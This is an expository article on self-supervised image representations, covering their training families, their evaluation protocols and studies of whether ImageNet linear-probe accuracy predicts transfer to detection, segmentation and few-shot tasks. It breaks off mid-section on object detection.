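# The universality of self-supervised representations across downstream tasks, and how to measure it

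## Self-supervised representations and the tests applied to them

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a training signal that comes from the data itself. For example, the network might have to fill in a hidden part of a photograph or work out which two pictures are altered copies of the same original. This training task is useful mainly for the features the network learns from it, which engineers then reuse for other jobs, such as identifying plant species, outlining objects or tracking a person through a video.

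Labels are expensive, so a single network whose features worked well for all of these downstream tasks would be very useful. Researchers call this property universality. It is hard to measure because they test self-supervised models in at least seven ways, and the tests often rank the same models differently.

A photograph of a red flower, at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, is a list of about 150,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The encoder is the network that turns this list into a shorter and more useful one, the representation. Most experiments use one of two encoder designs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 23 million weights, produces 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into patches, usually 16 pixels square, and produces one vector for each of the 196 patches plus an extra vector, the class token, that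 summarises the image. The training determines whether the representation still contains the flower's colour or its position in the frame.

A self-supervised network is trained on a pretext task, so called because nobody wants its solution for its own sake (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*). Older pretext tasks included predicting how an image had been rotated and restoring the colours of an image that had been turned grey. Newer methods mostly fall into five families. They are usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the labels.

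### What each training family rewards

Contrastive methods train an encoder to tell photographs apart. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each of the N photographs in a batch yields two "views", made by random augmentations: cropping, colour distortion and blur. The encoder processes every view, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps each representation to a vector z. For two views i and j of the same photograph the loss is

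$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a fixed "temperature" and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. Suppose the batch holds only the flower and a dog, τ is 0.5, the two flower views have similarity 0.9, and each dog view has similarity 0.1 to the first flower view. The fraction is then about 0.71 and the loss 0.34. Training lowers the loss by pulling the flower views together and pushing everything else away, other red flowers included.

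When cropping is the only augmentation, two crops of one photograph have nearly the same mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little else. Colour distortion prevents this, but it also means that redness no longer helps with the pretext task. Chen and colleagues discard the projection head after training and keep the layer before it, which scores more than 10 points higher on ImageNet. They conjecture that the head removes information about whatever the augmentations vary. Their own test supports this clearly for rotation but only weakly for colour. A classifier could recover an image's rotation 67.6% of the time from the layer before the head and 25.6% of the time after it, where guessing gives 25%. But it could still tell colour images from grey ones 97.4% of the time after the head, compared with 99.3% before.

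Contrastive training works better when each view of an image is compared with many views of other images, called negatives. SimCLR gets them from large batches; a batch of 8,192 images gives each view 16,382 negatives. MoCo, by He, Fan and colleagues, instead keeps a queue of up to 65,536 encoded images from recent batches, so it can use ordinary batch sizes. A second encoder computes the queue entries. Its weights are a slow moving average of the main encoder's weights, which keeps old and new entries comparable.

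Self-distillation methods train without negatives. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL; Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) trains an "online" network to predict the output of a "target" network that receives a different view of the same photograph. The target is a moving average of the online network. This training favors features of one flower view that make the other view's features predictable. The loss does not prevent collapse, where both networks output the same vector for every image and the prediction is perfect but useless. BYOL avoids collapse as long as it has both the moving average and a small predictor network on the online side. When Grill and colleagues removed either one, ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.5% to 0.3% or less, about the level of guessing.

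DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), follows the same plan but turns each output into a probability distribution and trains the student network to match the teacher's. To avoid collapse, it subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which keeps any single entry from dominating, and sharpens the result, which keeps the distribution from becoming uniform. The student also processes small crops while the teacher processes only large ones, so the student's output for a close-up of one petal has to match the teacher's output for the whole flower. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, adds a patch-level task, described in *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), in which the student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's features at those positions.

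SwAV, a clustering method, assigns views of images to a fixed number of learned clusters and trains the encoder to predict one view's cluster from another view of the same image. Unlike SimCLR, it does not push every image away from every other, so two photographs of red flowers may share a cluster. SwAV needs a constraint that spreads images across clusters, because otherwise they could all end up in one.

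Decorrelation methods prevent collapse by constraining feature statistics across the whole batch. Barlow Twins trains each feature to agree with itself across the two views and to be uncorrelated with all the others. VICReg uses three terms, described in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023). An invariance term draws the two views together, a variance term keeps every feature varying from image to image, and a covariance term stops features from duplicating each other. The boundaries between families are loose. The *Cookbook* groups SwAV with these methods, while *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) classes it under clustering.

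Masked reconstruction uses a single view of each image instead of a pair. The masked autoencoder (MAE) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides 75% of the patches, which leaves 49 of the flower's 196. The encoder processes only those 49. A small decoder then predicts the pixels of the missing patches, and the loss is the squared error on those pixels. The network needs information about colour and position to predict a petal's pixels, so MAE encourages it to keep details that SimCLR's augmentations make useless. Adding colour distortion slightly lowers MAE's fine-tuned accuracy, from 84.9% to 84.3%.

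### The test protocols

All the tests start from the trained encoder, without its projection head or decoder. They differ mainly in how much further training follows.

A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier to predict an image's class from the encoder's output. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this adds about two million weights, 2,048 for each of 1,000 classes. An image's score for "daisy" is a weighted sum of its features, so the probe can separate daisies from other flowers only if a flat boundary separates them in the feature space. The result is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring.

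A probe's score depends on the details of its training. He, Fan and colleagues searched for the best settings and chose a learning rate of 30, far higher than usual. The protocol of I-JEPA, a more recent method based on masking, trains 24 classifiers with different settings and reports the best result, according to *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026). *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) instead rescales the features first so that one learning rate suits every model. Probe scores from different papers can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the encoders.

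Nearest-neighbour classification (k-NN) removes the training. The tester stores the features of all labelled training images, finds the k that lie closest to the flower's, and lets them vote. Caron and colleagues added this test because linear and fine-tuned scores varied widely with settings such as the learning rate, and they found that 20 neighbours worked best for most of their models. Their ImageNet figures for ResNet-50 encoders put the two tests side by side:

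| Method | Family | Linear probe, top-1 (%) | k-NN, top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | contrastive | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| MoCo v2 | contrastive | 71.1 | 61.9 |
| Barlow Twins | decorrelation | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| BYOL | self-distillation | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| SwAV | clustering | 75.3 | 65.7 |
| DINO | self-distillation | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| Training with labels | supervised | 79.3 | 79.3 |

Every self-supervised model loses 7 to 10 points when the classifier has no weights to learn, while the supervised model loses none.

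Few-shot classification measures how well a model's frozen features distinguish classes when only a few labelled images of each are available. Ericsson and colleagues use a "5-way 20-shot" version, in which they draw five classes at random, average the features of 20 labelled images from each class into a centre, and assign each new image to the class with the nearest centre. They repeat this 600 times and report the mean accuracy with a confidence interval.

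Fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the encoder and trains all the weights on the downstream task. It usually gives the highest accuracy and takes the most compute, but it can hide differences between encoders. On a dataset of car models, Chen and colleagues found that frozen SimCLR features reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for supervised features. After fine-tuning, SimCLR reached 92.1% and the supervised network 91.4%. A network trained from random weights reached 91.3%, so neither kind of pre-training added much on this dataset. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects with far fewer images, the network trained from random weights reached only 72.5%, compared with 94.1% for SimCLR.

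A variant fine-tunes the whole encoder on only 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labelled images, about 13 or 128 per class. Pre-training matters much more with so few labels. With 1% of the labels, Grill and colleagues report top-1 accuracy of 53.2% for BYOL and 25.4% for a network trained only on the labelled images.

Object detection requires adding more to the encoder. The encoder becomes the "backbone" of a detector such as Faster R-CNN, whose extra layers propose boxes and classify their contents. Scoring begins with intersection-over-union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the flower is 10 by 10 and the predicted box is the same size but 2 units to the right, they share 80 units of area and cover 120, for an IoU of 0.67. The prediction counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but a miss at 0.75.

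Average precision (AP) summarizes a ranked list of such detections. Suppose the test images contain two flowers and the detector returns three boxes, in order of confidence: the box just described, a false alarm, and a box on the second flower with an IoU of 0.8. At the 0.5 threshold, the first and third boxes are hits. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the average over the two flowers is 0.83. At 0.75, only the third box is a hit. Precision there is 1/3 and the other flower contributes zero, so AP drops to 0.17. Benchmarks use a slightly more elaborate calculation and average the result over classes. AP50 and AP75 are the scores at the two thresholds, and AP without a number, as in the COCO benchmark, is the average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

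The measured advantage of a self-supervised representation can depend on the metric and the detector. In one comparison on the Pascal VOC images, He, Fan and colleagues found MoCo ahead of supervised pre-training by only 0.2 points on AP50 but by 3.8 points on AP75, which suggests that its advantage lay in placing boxes precisely. MoCo's lead in AP was 2.4 points with one detector design and 0.6 with another. Balestriero and colleagues note that detection and segmentation have no standard protocol, and that some researchers fine-tune the encoder while others only extract features from it.

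Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, again with extra layers on top of the encoder. The usual score is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), which is the pixel IoU of each class averaged over the classes. Suppose a 100-pixel picture has 20 flower pixels, and the model labels 25 pixels as flower, 15 of them correctly. The IoU is 15/30, or 0.50, for the flower and 70/85, or 0.82, for the background. The mIoU is 0.66, although 85% of the pixels have the right label. Averaging by class gives the flower as much weight as the larger background, so a poor outline of the flower still lowers the score noticeably.

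Tracking can test spatial detail without further training. On DAVIS 2017, a set of short videos, the tester starts from a correct outline of each object in the first frame and carries the labels forward by matching each patch to the most similar patches in earlier frames. The score averages region overlap and contour accuracy. Caron and colleagues report 71.4 for a DINO model with 8-pixel patches and 62.3 for one with 16-pixel patches, so a good part of the score depends on patch size.

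### Two senses of a good result

The linear probe on ImageNet became the standard test. Balestriero and colleagues trace linear probing to work by Zhang and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. They say it is popular because it reaches high accuracy, takes little compute, resembles the way people use features in practice, and relies on a classifier too weak to make up for poor features, so the score reflects the encoder. It also yields a single number on a dataset already in wide use, which can be compared with a familiar supervised baseline. Chen and colleagues call it a "proxy for representation quality". The proxy is biased, though, because the encoders usually train on ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one object in plain view, and the probe tests them on more photographs of the same kind.

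A linear probe measures how useful an encoder's features are when the encoder is frozen, but not how good a starting point the encoder is for fine-tuning. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" reports that a large Vision Transformer pretrained with MAE reaches 73.5% accuracy with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. The same network trained from scratch with labels reaches 82.5%, so MAE is nine points worse than supervised training on the first test and more than two points better on the second. Deepening the decoder from one block to eight raised the linear-probe score from 65.5% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned score only from 84.8% to 84.9%. He, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's last layers specialising in reconstruction when the decoder is shallow, which makes the features less useful to a linear probe but is easily corrected by fine-tuning.

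Part of the gap comes from the probe. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) attributes MAE's low linear scores to information being scattered over the patches, whereas DINO-type training gathers it in the class token. Attentive probing learns how much weight to give each patch before the linear classifier. Because the encoder stays frozen, a better score means that the features already contained the information and the simpler head did not extract it.

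Universality is a stricter requirement when the encoder is frozen. Fine-tuning one encoder for twenty tasks produces twenty encoders, and their scores show how well the original adapts. With a frozen encoder, the same features have to serve both a task that depends on a flower's colour and one that should ignore it.

### Universal over what, with what, and compared with what

A claim that a representation is universal needs to specify the family of tasks, since success at naming objects in ordinary photographs implies little about medical scans or depth estimation. It also needs to specify the head and whether the encoder may change along with it.

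Usage varies most on the last of these, the standard of comparison. Many papers compare a self-supervised encoder with a supervised one, which is a low standard on tasks far from ImageNet. Ericsson and colleagues also compare 13 self-supervised models with one another, and call universal pre-training unsolved because no single method is best on every task. By that standard, a model that came a close second on every task would fail. *On the Universality of Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires performance comparable to the best task-specific model on all test tasks, and turns this into a formal score. A model that always came second would pass if the winners were not far ahead. But applying this standard depends on knowing how well the best possible model would do on each task, which nobody knows for most real tasks.

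## Do ImageNet scores predict transfer? Comparisons across forty tasks

An engineer who needs an encoder for a new task can rarely test every published model on it. A common shortcut is to take the model with the best linear-probe score on ImageNet, which works only if models that rank high on ImageNet also rank high on other tasks. Researchers tested this in several large comparisons between 2018 and 2024. The models they compared are now old, so which one ranked first no longer matters much, but the results still help in judging how well a single score predicts performance across many tasks.

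### The result for supervised models

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) trained 16 network designs on ImageNet with labels, using the same settings for each. They tested the networks on 12 other classification datasets, with images of subjects such as car models, pet breeds, textures and scenes. They scored each network twice, with a linear probe on frozen features and after fine-tuning.

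To compare networks across datasets of different difficulty, they averaged log-odds instead of accuracies. The reason is that one point of accuracy means more near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The log-odds of an accuracy p are

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 51% accuracy adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Suppose one encoder scores 50% and 98% on two datasets and another scores 52% and 97%. The second has the higher average accuracy (74.5% against 74%), but the first has the higher average log-odds (1.95 against 1.78) because its one-point lead on the easy dataset counts for more than its two-point deficit on the hard one.

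Kornblith and colleagues then computed Pearson's correlation coefficient r between the networks' averages and their ImageNet log-odds. This coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. They found r = 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning, so for these networks and datasets, ranking by ImageNet accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking by transfer performance.

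### Thirteen self-supervised models

In 2020, Ericsson and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on 13 downloaded self-supervised models and a standard supervised model. All 14 were ResNet-50 encoders trained on the same ImageNet images, so neither the architecture nor the data could explain a difference between them. They classified eight of the self-supervised methods as contrastive, including BYOL, and five as clustering methods.

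The tasks fell into four groups:

- Many-shot recognition used 11 of Kornblith's 12 datasets, with 2,000 to 75,000 training images each. Ericsson and colleagues tested every model on each dataset twice, once frozen with a linear classifier and once fine-tuned.
- Few-shot recognition used ten of those datasets, plus four that look progressively less like ImageNet: diseased crop leaves, satellite photographs, skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays. The encoder stayed frozen.
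- Detection used Pascal VOC, again in a frozen and a fine-tuned version. "Frozen" was not quite literal, since the last block of the encoder still trained.
- Dense prediction consisted of semantic segmentation on the ADE20K dataset, with fine-tuning, and surface normal estimation on indoor scenes, with a frozen encoder. A surface normal is the direction that the surface at a given pixel faces.

The 40 tasks include frozen and fine-tuned versions as separate tasks. The images come from a smaller set of 15 recognition datasets, one detection benchmark and two dense prediction benchmarks.

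For each group, Ericsson and colleagues correlated the log-odds of ImageNet accuracy with the average log-odds of the transfer scores. They scored detection by AP50, segmentation by mIoU, and surface normals by the share of pixels whose predicted direction was within 11.25 degrees of the truth. The last column below gives an approximate 95% interval from the standard formula for a correlation among 14 models.

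| Tasks | Encoder | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot recognition | frozen | 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| Many-shot recognition | fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| Few-shot, ten familiar datasets | frozen | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Few-shot, four unfamiliar datasets | frozen | 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.86 |
| Detection | mostly frozen | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Detection | fine-tuned | 0.33 | −0.24 to 0.73 |
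| Surface normals | frozen | 0.43 | −0.13 to 0.78 |
| Semantic segmentation | fine-tuned | 0.19 | −0.38 to 0.65 |

The square of r is the share of the variation between models that a linear fit to their ImageNet scores accounts for. It is about 86% for many-shot recognition with frozen features and 4% for segmentation. The two detection rows use the same images and detector, yet r drops from 0.79 with the encoder frozen to 0.33 when the whole encoder is fine-tuned. The ImageNet probe also tests frozen features, which may be why it predicts the frozen version better.

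The group averages hide some variation. Among the four unfamiliar few-shot datasets, ImageNet accuracy had no relationship with results on skin lesions. It did correlate with results on chest X-rays, but even the best model scored only 31.5% there, where guessing gives 20%.

### Which models won where

The pattern is easier to see in individual models, selected here from the tables of Ericsson and colleagues. The many-shot column is the average over 11 datasets with a frozen encoder, and both few-shot columns use 20 labelled images per class. Higher is better in every column except the surface normal error.

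| Model | ImageNet probe (%) | Many-shot, frozen (%) | Few-shot cars (%) | Few-shot skin lesions (%) | Detection, fine-tuned (AP) | Surface normals (mean error, degrees) | Segmentation (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 60.6 | 62.41 | 53.04 | 53.79 | 50.51 | 33.69 | 25.30 |
| PCL-v1 | 61.5 | 56.73 | 47.44 | 38.01 | 53.93 | 37.90 | 29.83 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.7 | 75.07 | 64.25 | 53.15 | 51.42 | 28.77 | 29.60 |
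| BYOL | 74.3 | 77.05 | 71.01 | 53.76 | 54.91 | 30.56 | 29.40 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 | 78.92 | 69.50 | 49.91 | 51.03 | 30.19 | 27.44 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 77.97 | 67.83 | 47.08 | 52.07 | 31.64 | 29.61 |
| Supervised | 77.2 | 73.75 | 82.72 | 48.79 | 53.26 | 33.52 | 25.63 |

DeepCluster-v2, a clustering method related to SwAV, averaged 78.92% on the many-shot datasets, five points above the supervised model. Its lead was largest on datasets that require fine distinctions, such as aircraft types, where it scored 54.5% to the supervised model's 43.6%. The supervised model beat every self-supervised one on only one of the 11 datasets, pet breeds, and most of those breeds are themselves ImageNet classes, as Kornblith and colleagues had pointed out. Fine-tuning shrank the gap between the two averages to about one point, 85.56% against 84.60%.

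With only 20 labelled images per class, the supervised model came first on eight of the ten familiar datasets, and on cars it was more than 11 points ahead of BYOL, the best self-supervised model. The same frozen features had scored below DeepCluster-v2 on cars when labels were plentiful, but the few-shot test used a different classifier, one with no weights to train. Caron and colleagues' nearest-neighbour results show the same pattern. A likely explanation is that training with labels packs images of one class close together, while self-supervised features need a trained classifier to pick out the directions that matter.

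Ericsson and colleagues explained the supervised model's poor many-shot result on aircraft differently. They covered parts of an image to see which regions changed the features most, and found that these were mainly sky for the supervised model. This cannot be the full explanation, because the same features had the best few-shot result on aircraft by six points.

The supervised model lost its advantage on the four unfamiliar datasets, and several self-supervised models beat it on each one. The ranking was oddest on skin lesions, where MoCo-v1, next to last on ImageNet at 60.6%, scored 53.79%, and SwAV, the best self-supervised model on ImageNet at 75.3%, scored 47.08%. The 95% intervals are about half a point either way, so this gap is not due to chance, and MoCo-v1 also beat SwAV with 5 or 50 labelled images per class. MoCo-v1's lead over BYOL was only 0.03 points, well within the margin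 of error.

A method's training family predicted its skin-lesion score much better than its ImageNet accuracy did. All five clustering methods scored below 50%, and seven of the eight contrastive methods scored above 52%. Skin lesions have little of the object structure found in ImageNet photographs. Perhaps clusters that sort objects well group textures badly, but the study did not test that.

The ImageNet leader was not the best encoder for either dense task. SimCLR-v2, sixth among the self-supervised models on ImageNet, had the lowest surface normal error, nearly five degrees below the supervised model's. PCL-v1, a clustering method from 2020, had the worst many-shot average of all 14 models but the best segmentation score.

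### Why the two studies disagree

The correlations of r = 0.99 and r = 0.19 describe different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. On the many-shot datasets that the studies share, Ericsson and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 with frozen features and 0.86 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.99 and 0.96 in the earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues. The low correlations come from detection, dense prediction and unfamiliar images, none of which the earlier study included.

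The studies also varied different things. Kornblith's 16 networks ranged from a MobileNet with 2.2 million weights to a NASNet with 84.7 million, and a better architecture tends to do better on every task. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same architectures from random weights on each new dataset, ImageNet accuracy still correlated with the results (r = 0.55, and r = 0.86 on the five larger datasets). Some of their original correlation therefore reflects architecture rather than features learned on ImageNet. In the self-supervised study, every encoder had the same architecture and only the training methods differed, which removed this source of correlation. A training method can help one kind of task at the expense of another, as SimCLR's colour distortion does when it makes features less sensitive to colour.

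Kornblith's team also controlled how the networks were trained. When they repeated the frozen-feature test with publicly available versions of their networks, r fell from 0.99 to 0.37, too low to distinguish from zero with 16 networks. They traced the drop to four training settings, including label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability onto the wrong classes, and dropout, which switches off random features during training. Together the four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they changed frozen-feature transfer by about as much as the gap between the worst and best networks. The settings mattered much less after fine-tuning.

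This result is the best experimental evidence that two encoders can score similarly on ImageNet but perform very differently on other tasks because of details that comparison tables usually omit. It is also directly relevant to the self-supervised study, which downloaded all 14 of its models from public sources.

### Limits of the forty-task study

The downloaded models differed in more than their training method, and Ericsson and colleagues list the differences in an appendix. Five of the models (InsDis, MoCo-v1, PCL-v1, PCL-v2 and PIRL) trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), the other eight for 400 to 1,000, and the supervised model for 120. Batch sizes ranged from 256 to 4,096. SwAV, DeepCluster-v2 and SeLa-v2 used many small crops of each image. Most of the older methods did not blur their images, while the newer ones did.

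The five models with the shortest training also have the five lowest ImageNet scores. A correlation across all the models therefore mixes the effects of longer training and newer recipes with the effect of the method itself. In a rough check using the published scores of only the eight models that trained for 400 epochs or more, the many-shot correlation is still about 0.8, but the surface normal correlation drops to about 0.2. Eight models are too few to establish either figure, but they suggest that much of the surface normal correlation across all the models came from a gap between early and late models.

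The whole table is limited by the small number of models. The intervals for fine-tuned detection, surface normals and segmentation all include both zero and values above 0.6. ImageNet accuracy is therefore probably a worse guide to these tasks than to many-shot recognition, but the study cannot show that it is useless for them. The intervals are also a little too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when several are successive versions of one method.

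A single model can also change a correlation coefficient substantially. The published segmentation scores reproduce r = 0.19 only if the supervised model, which ranked first on ImageNet and next to last on segmentation, is included as the fourteenth point. The 13 self-supervised models alone give about 0.5. Removing the supervised model barely changes the surface normal coefficient, from 0.43 to about 0.47. So the claim that ImageNet accuracy barely predicts segmentation performance depends heavily on comparing supervised with self-supervised models. Nayman (2024), in *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, reported a similar effect in classification, where the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer dropped significantly when self-supervised models were added to the supervised ones.

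The segmentation scores also fall into two oddly separate groups. Eight of the 14 models have pixel accuracies between 74.7% and 75.0%, and the other six are between 61.8% and 68.0%. Differences in feature quality would normally spread the models out more evenly. The shared training settings, with a batch size of two and one learning rate for every model, may have suited some encoders and not others, but the study reports no repeated segmentation runs that could help test this. PCL-v1 ranks first by only 0.17 points of mIoU.

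The ImageNet scores came from the original papers, which used different training procedures for their linear classifiers. Nobody varied the ImageNet score while holding everything else fixed, so none of the correlations show that raising it would improve transfer. Longer training might improve both, but a change that helps only the ImageNet probe, like the regularisers in Kornblith's experiment, might make transfer worse.

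Ericsson and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare the ImageNet encoders with encoders trained without labels on images from each target domain. Their study can therefore rank the available encoders on skin lesions, but it cannot show how far the best of them falls short of what a specialised encoder could do.

### The choice of tasks

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) came a year before the forty-task study and treated the choice of tasks as the main problem. The goal was good performance on any task that a person could solve by sight alone, and the benchmark, VTAB, samples 19 such tasks in three groups. Seven "natural" tasks use ordinary photographs, four "specialized" tasks use satellite or medical images, and eight "structured" tasks test the layout of a scene, for example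 by counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest vehicle or estimating the camera's elevation. Each model got 1,000 labelled examples per task and could not train on any of the test datasets beforehand.

Zhai and colleagues compared 18 methods using ResNet-50 or very similar networks, and fine-tuned every one. Average accuracy was 42.1% for a network trained from random weights, 59.6% for the best self-supervised method, which predicts how an image has been rotated, and 65.6% for supervised training. The self-supervised methods did much worse than supervised training on natural tasks, about as well on specialized ones, and slightly better on structured ones. Adding the rotation task to supervised training raised the average to 67.5%, with much of the gain on structured tasks. All of these self-supervised methods predate SimCLR, so the results show a deficit on natural images only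 for an earlier generation of methods.

ImageNet features sometimes hurt performance. With careful tuning and 1,000 labels, a network trained from random weights estimated camera elevation with 79.1% accuracy, while the supervised ImageNet network reached 57.8%. A network trained to recognize objects from any angle seems to discard information about the angle, which this task requires.

Zhai and colleagues also found that a linear probe on the target task could not replace fine-tuning. The supervised model's average was 65.6% with fine-tuning and 57.3% with linear probing, and the two tests ranked the methods quite differently on many of the specialized and structured tasks. An encoder taken from an image generator, conditional BigGAN, beat two self-supervised methods under linear probing but did clearly worse than both after fine-tuning. An ImageNet probe can therefore mislead an engineer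 both because ImageNet differs from the target task and because linear probing differs from fine-tuning.

VTAB doesn't include any task that needs an output for each pixel, because its designers turned all 19 tasks into classification to run them with the same code. A depth task, for example, becomes a choice among distance ranges. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 32 models on all 19 tasks and found that the ranking depended on which of VTAB's three task groups went into the score. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks could therefore have produced another winner.

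### Later comparisons

The largest of the later studies, *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023), seems at first to contradict the forty-task study. It covered more than 1,500 training runs on classification, detection, segmentation, image retrieval and tests with unfamiliar image styles. It converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model, and compared the rankings of models between pairs of tasks. The rank correlation was typically above 0.8, and the paper concluded that the best encoders tended to be good at everything.

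The encoders in that study differed in architecture, size and training data, much as Kornblith's networks had differed in design. The overall winner was a supervised ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-21k, which is far larger than the usual ImageNet. The other encoders included plain ResNet-50s trained on the smaller set. Such differences in resources raise or lower a model's performance on every task at once, which raises the correlations between tasks. Ericsson's design removed most of these differences and so revealed the trade-offs between training methods. The two results are compatible. Someone choosing among all available encoders can expect the best-resourced ones to do well on most tasks, but a researcher comparing pretext tasks on equal terms cannot rely on one task to predict the rest.

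Even in the larger study, the agreement depended on which models were included. The rank correlation between classification and retrieval was only 0.49, but rose to 0.8 when Goldblum and colleagues left out two encoders, MAE and the depth-estimation model MiDaS. Models trained to reconstruct pixels or estimate depth might be better at tasks other than classification, so excluding them removes evidence against universality. The researchers also used publicly available models, tested almost none larger than ConvNeXt-Base, and warned that rankings could change at larger scale.

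For classification, the ImageNet linear probe predicted transfer well. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested 26 self-supervised models on 11 datasets under the same evaluation settings. The probe was the best single predictor of how the models ranked on other datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for nearest-neighbour accuracy. To predict results after fine-tuning on a new dataset, however, they recommended fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels, which is closer to the later use because most new datasets are small.

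The evidence from few-shot learning is less settled. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) found that ImageNet accuracy predicted few-shot results well across 32 self-supervised models, but not across supervised ones. The best self-supervised model also beat every supervised model, whereas in the 2020 study the supervised model won most few-shot tests on familiar images. The 2023 study included a wider range of training methods and architectures, so the supervised lead in 2020 may have reflected the models available then.

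ImageNet accuracy was still a weaker predictor of transfer to tasks other than recognition. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Marks and Cheng, 2024) tested 22 self-supervised models with frozen encoders on tasks that involve shape and space but no object names, such as separating an object from its background, estimating depth, and matching points between two views of a scene. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 70% of the variation in separating objects from backgrounds (r ≈ 0.84), but for much less of the variation in three-dimensional tasks such as estimating indoor surface normals.

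Chen, Marks and Cheng described Ericsson's study as showing a weak correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on other tasks, though Goldblum and colleagues had described it as showing a strong one. Each summary fits only some rows of the correlation table.

The most useful cases in the 2024 study are pairs of models with similar ImageNet scores but different results on other tasks. MAE did worse than most other models on the spatial tasks despite competitive recognition scores, while MaskFeat did better than most models with similar recognition scores. Both use a ViT-B/16 encoder and hide patches, but MAE predicts the pixels in each missing patch, while MaskFeat predicts a summary of the edge directions.

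## Detection, tracking and learning from few labels: where model rankings change

Correlations across many encoders show that rankings change from task to task, but not which encoders change places or why. This is easier to see by following a few well-known methods. *Self-Supervised Learning via Maximum Entropy Coding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collects results for SimCLR, MoCo v1 and v2, SwAV, Barlow Twins and BYOL on the linear probe, object detection, classification with few labels and video tracking, to compare them with the new training method it proposes. All the encoders are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels.

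Training length changes the ranking of the methods even on the linear probe. Most of the probe scores below come from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* by Chen and He (2020), who retrained every method except Barlow Twins with two full-size views per image. Their own method, SimSiam, is roughly BYOL without the moving average.

| Method | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs | 800 epochs |
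|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.5 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| SimSiam | 68.1 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| SwAV | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| MoCo v2 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 67.3 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| BYOL | 66.5 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

BYOL ties for last place at 100 epochs and is first at 800, while SimSiam drops from first to fifth. A comparison between tasks is therefore only fair if the models trained for the same number of epochs for each task. SwAV's 71.8% is lower than the 75.3% in earlier comparisons because the earlier SwAV models also trained on small crops.

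### Object detection

Liu and colleagues' detection results do not meet that condition. Their scores for SimCLR and BYOL match Chen and He's 200-epoch reruns, but their MoCo v2 score on Pascal VOC is 57.4 AP. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) lists that as the 800-epoch result and gives 57.0 for 200 epochs. Their COCO score for SwAV is 38.4, compared with 37.6 in the 200-epoch reruns. The original Barlow Twins model was trained for 1,000 epochs. The next table includes only 200-epoch results. The MoCo v1 figures come from He and colleagues and the rest from Chen and He, who fine-tuned the whole network on each detection dataset and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

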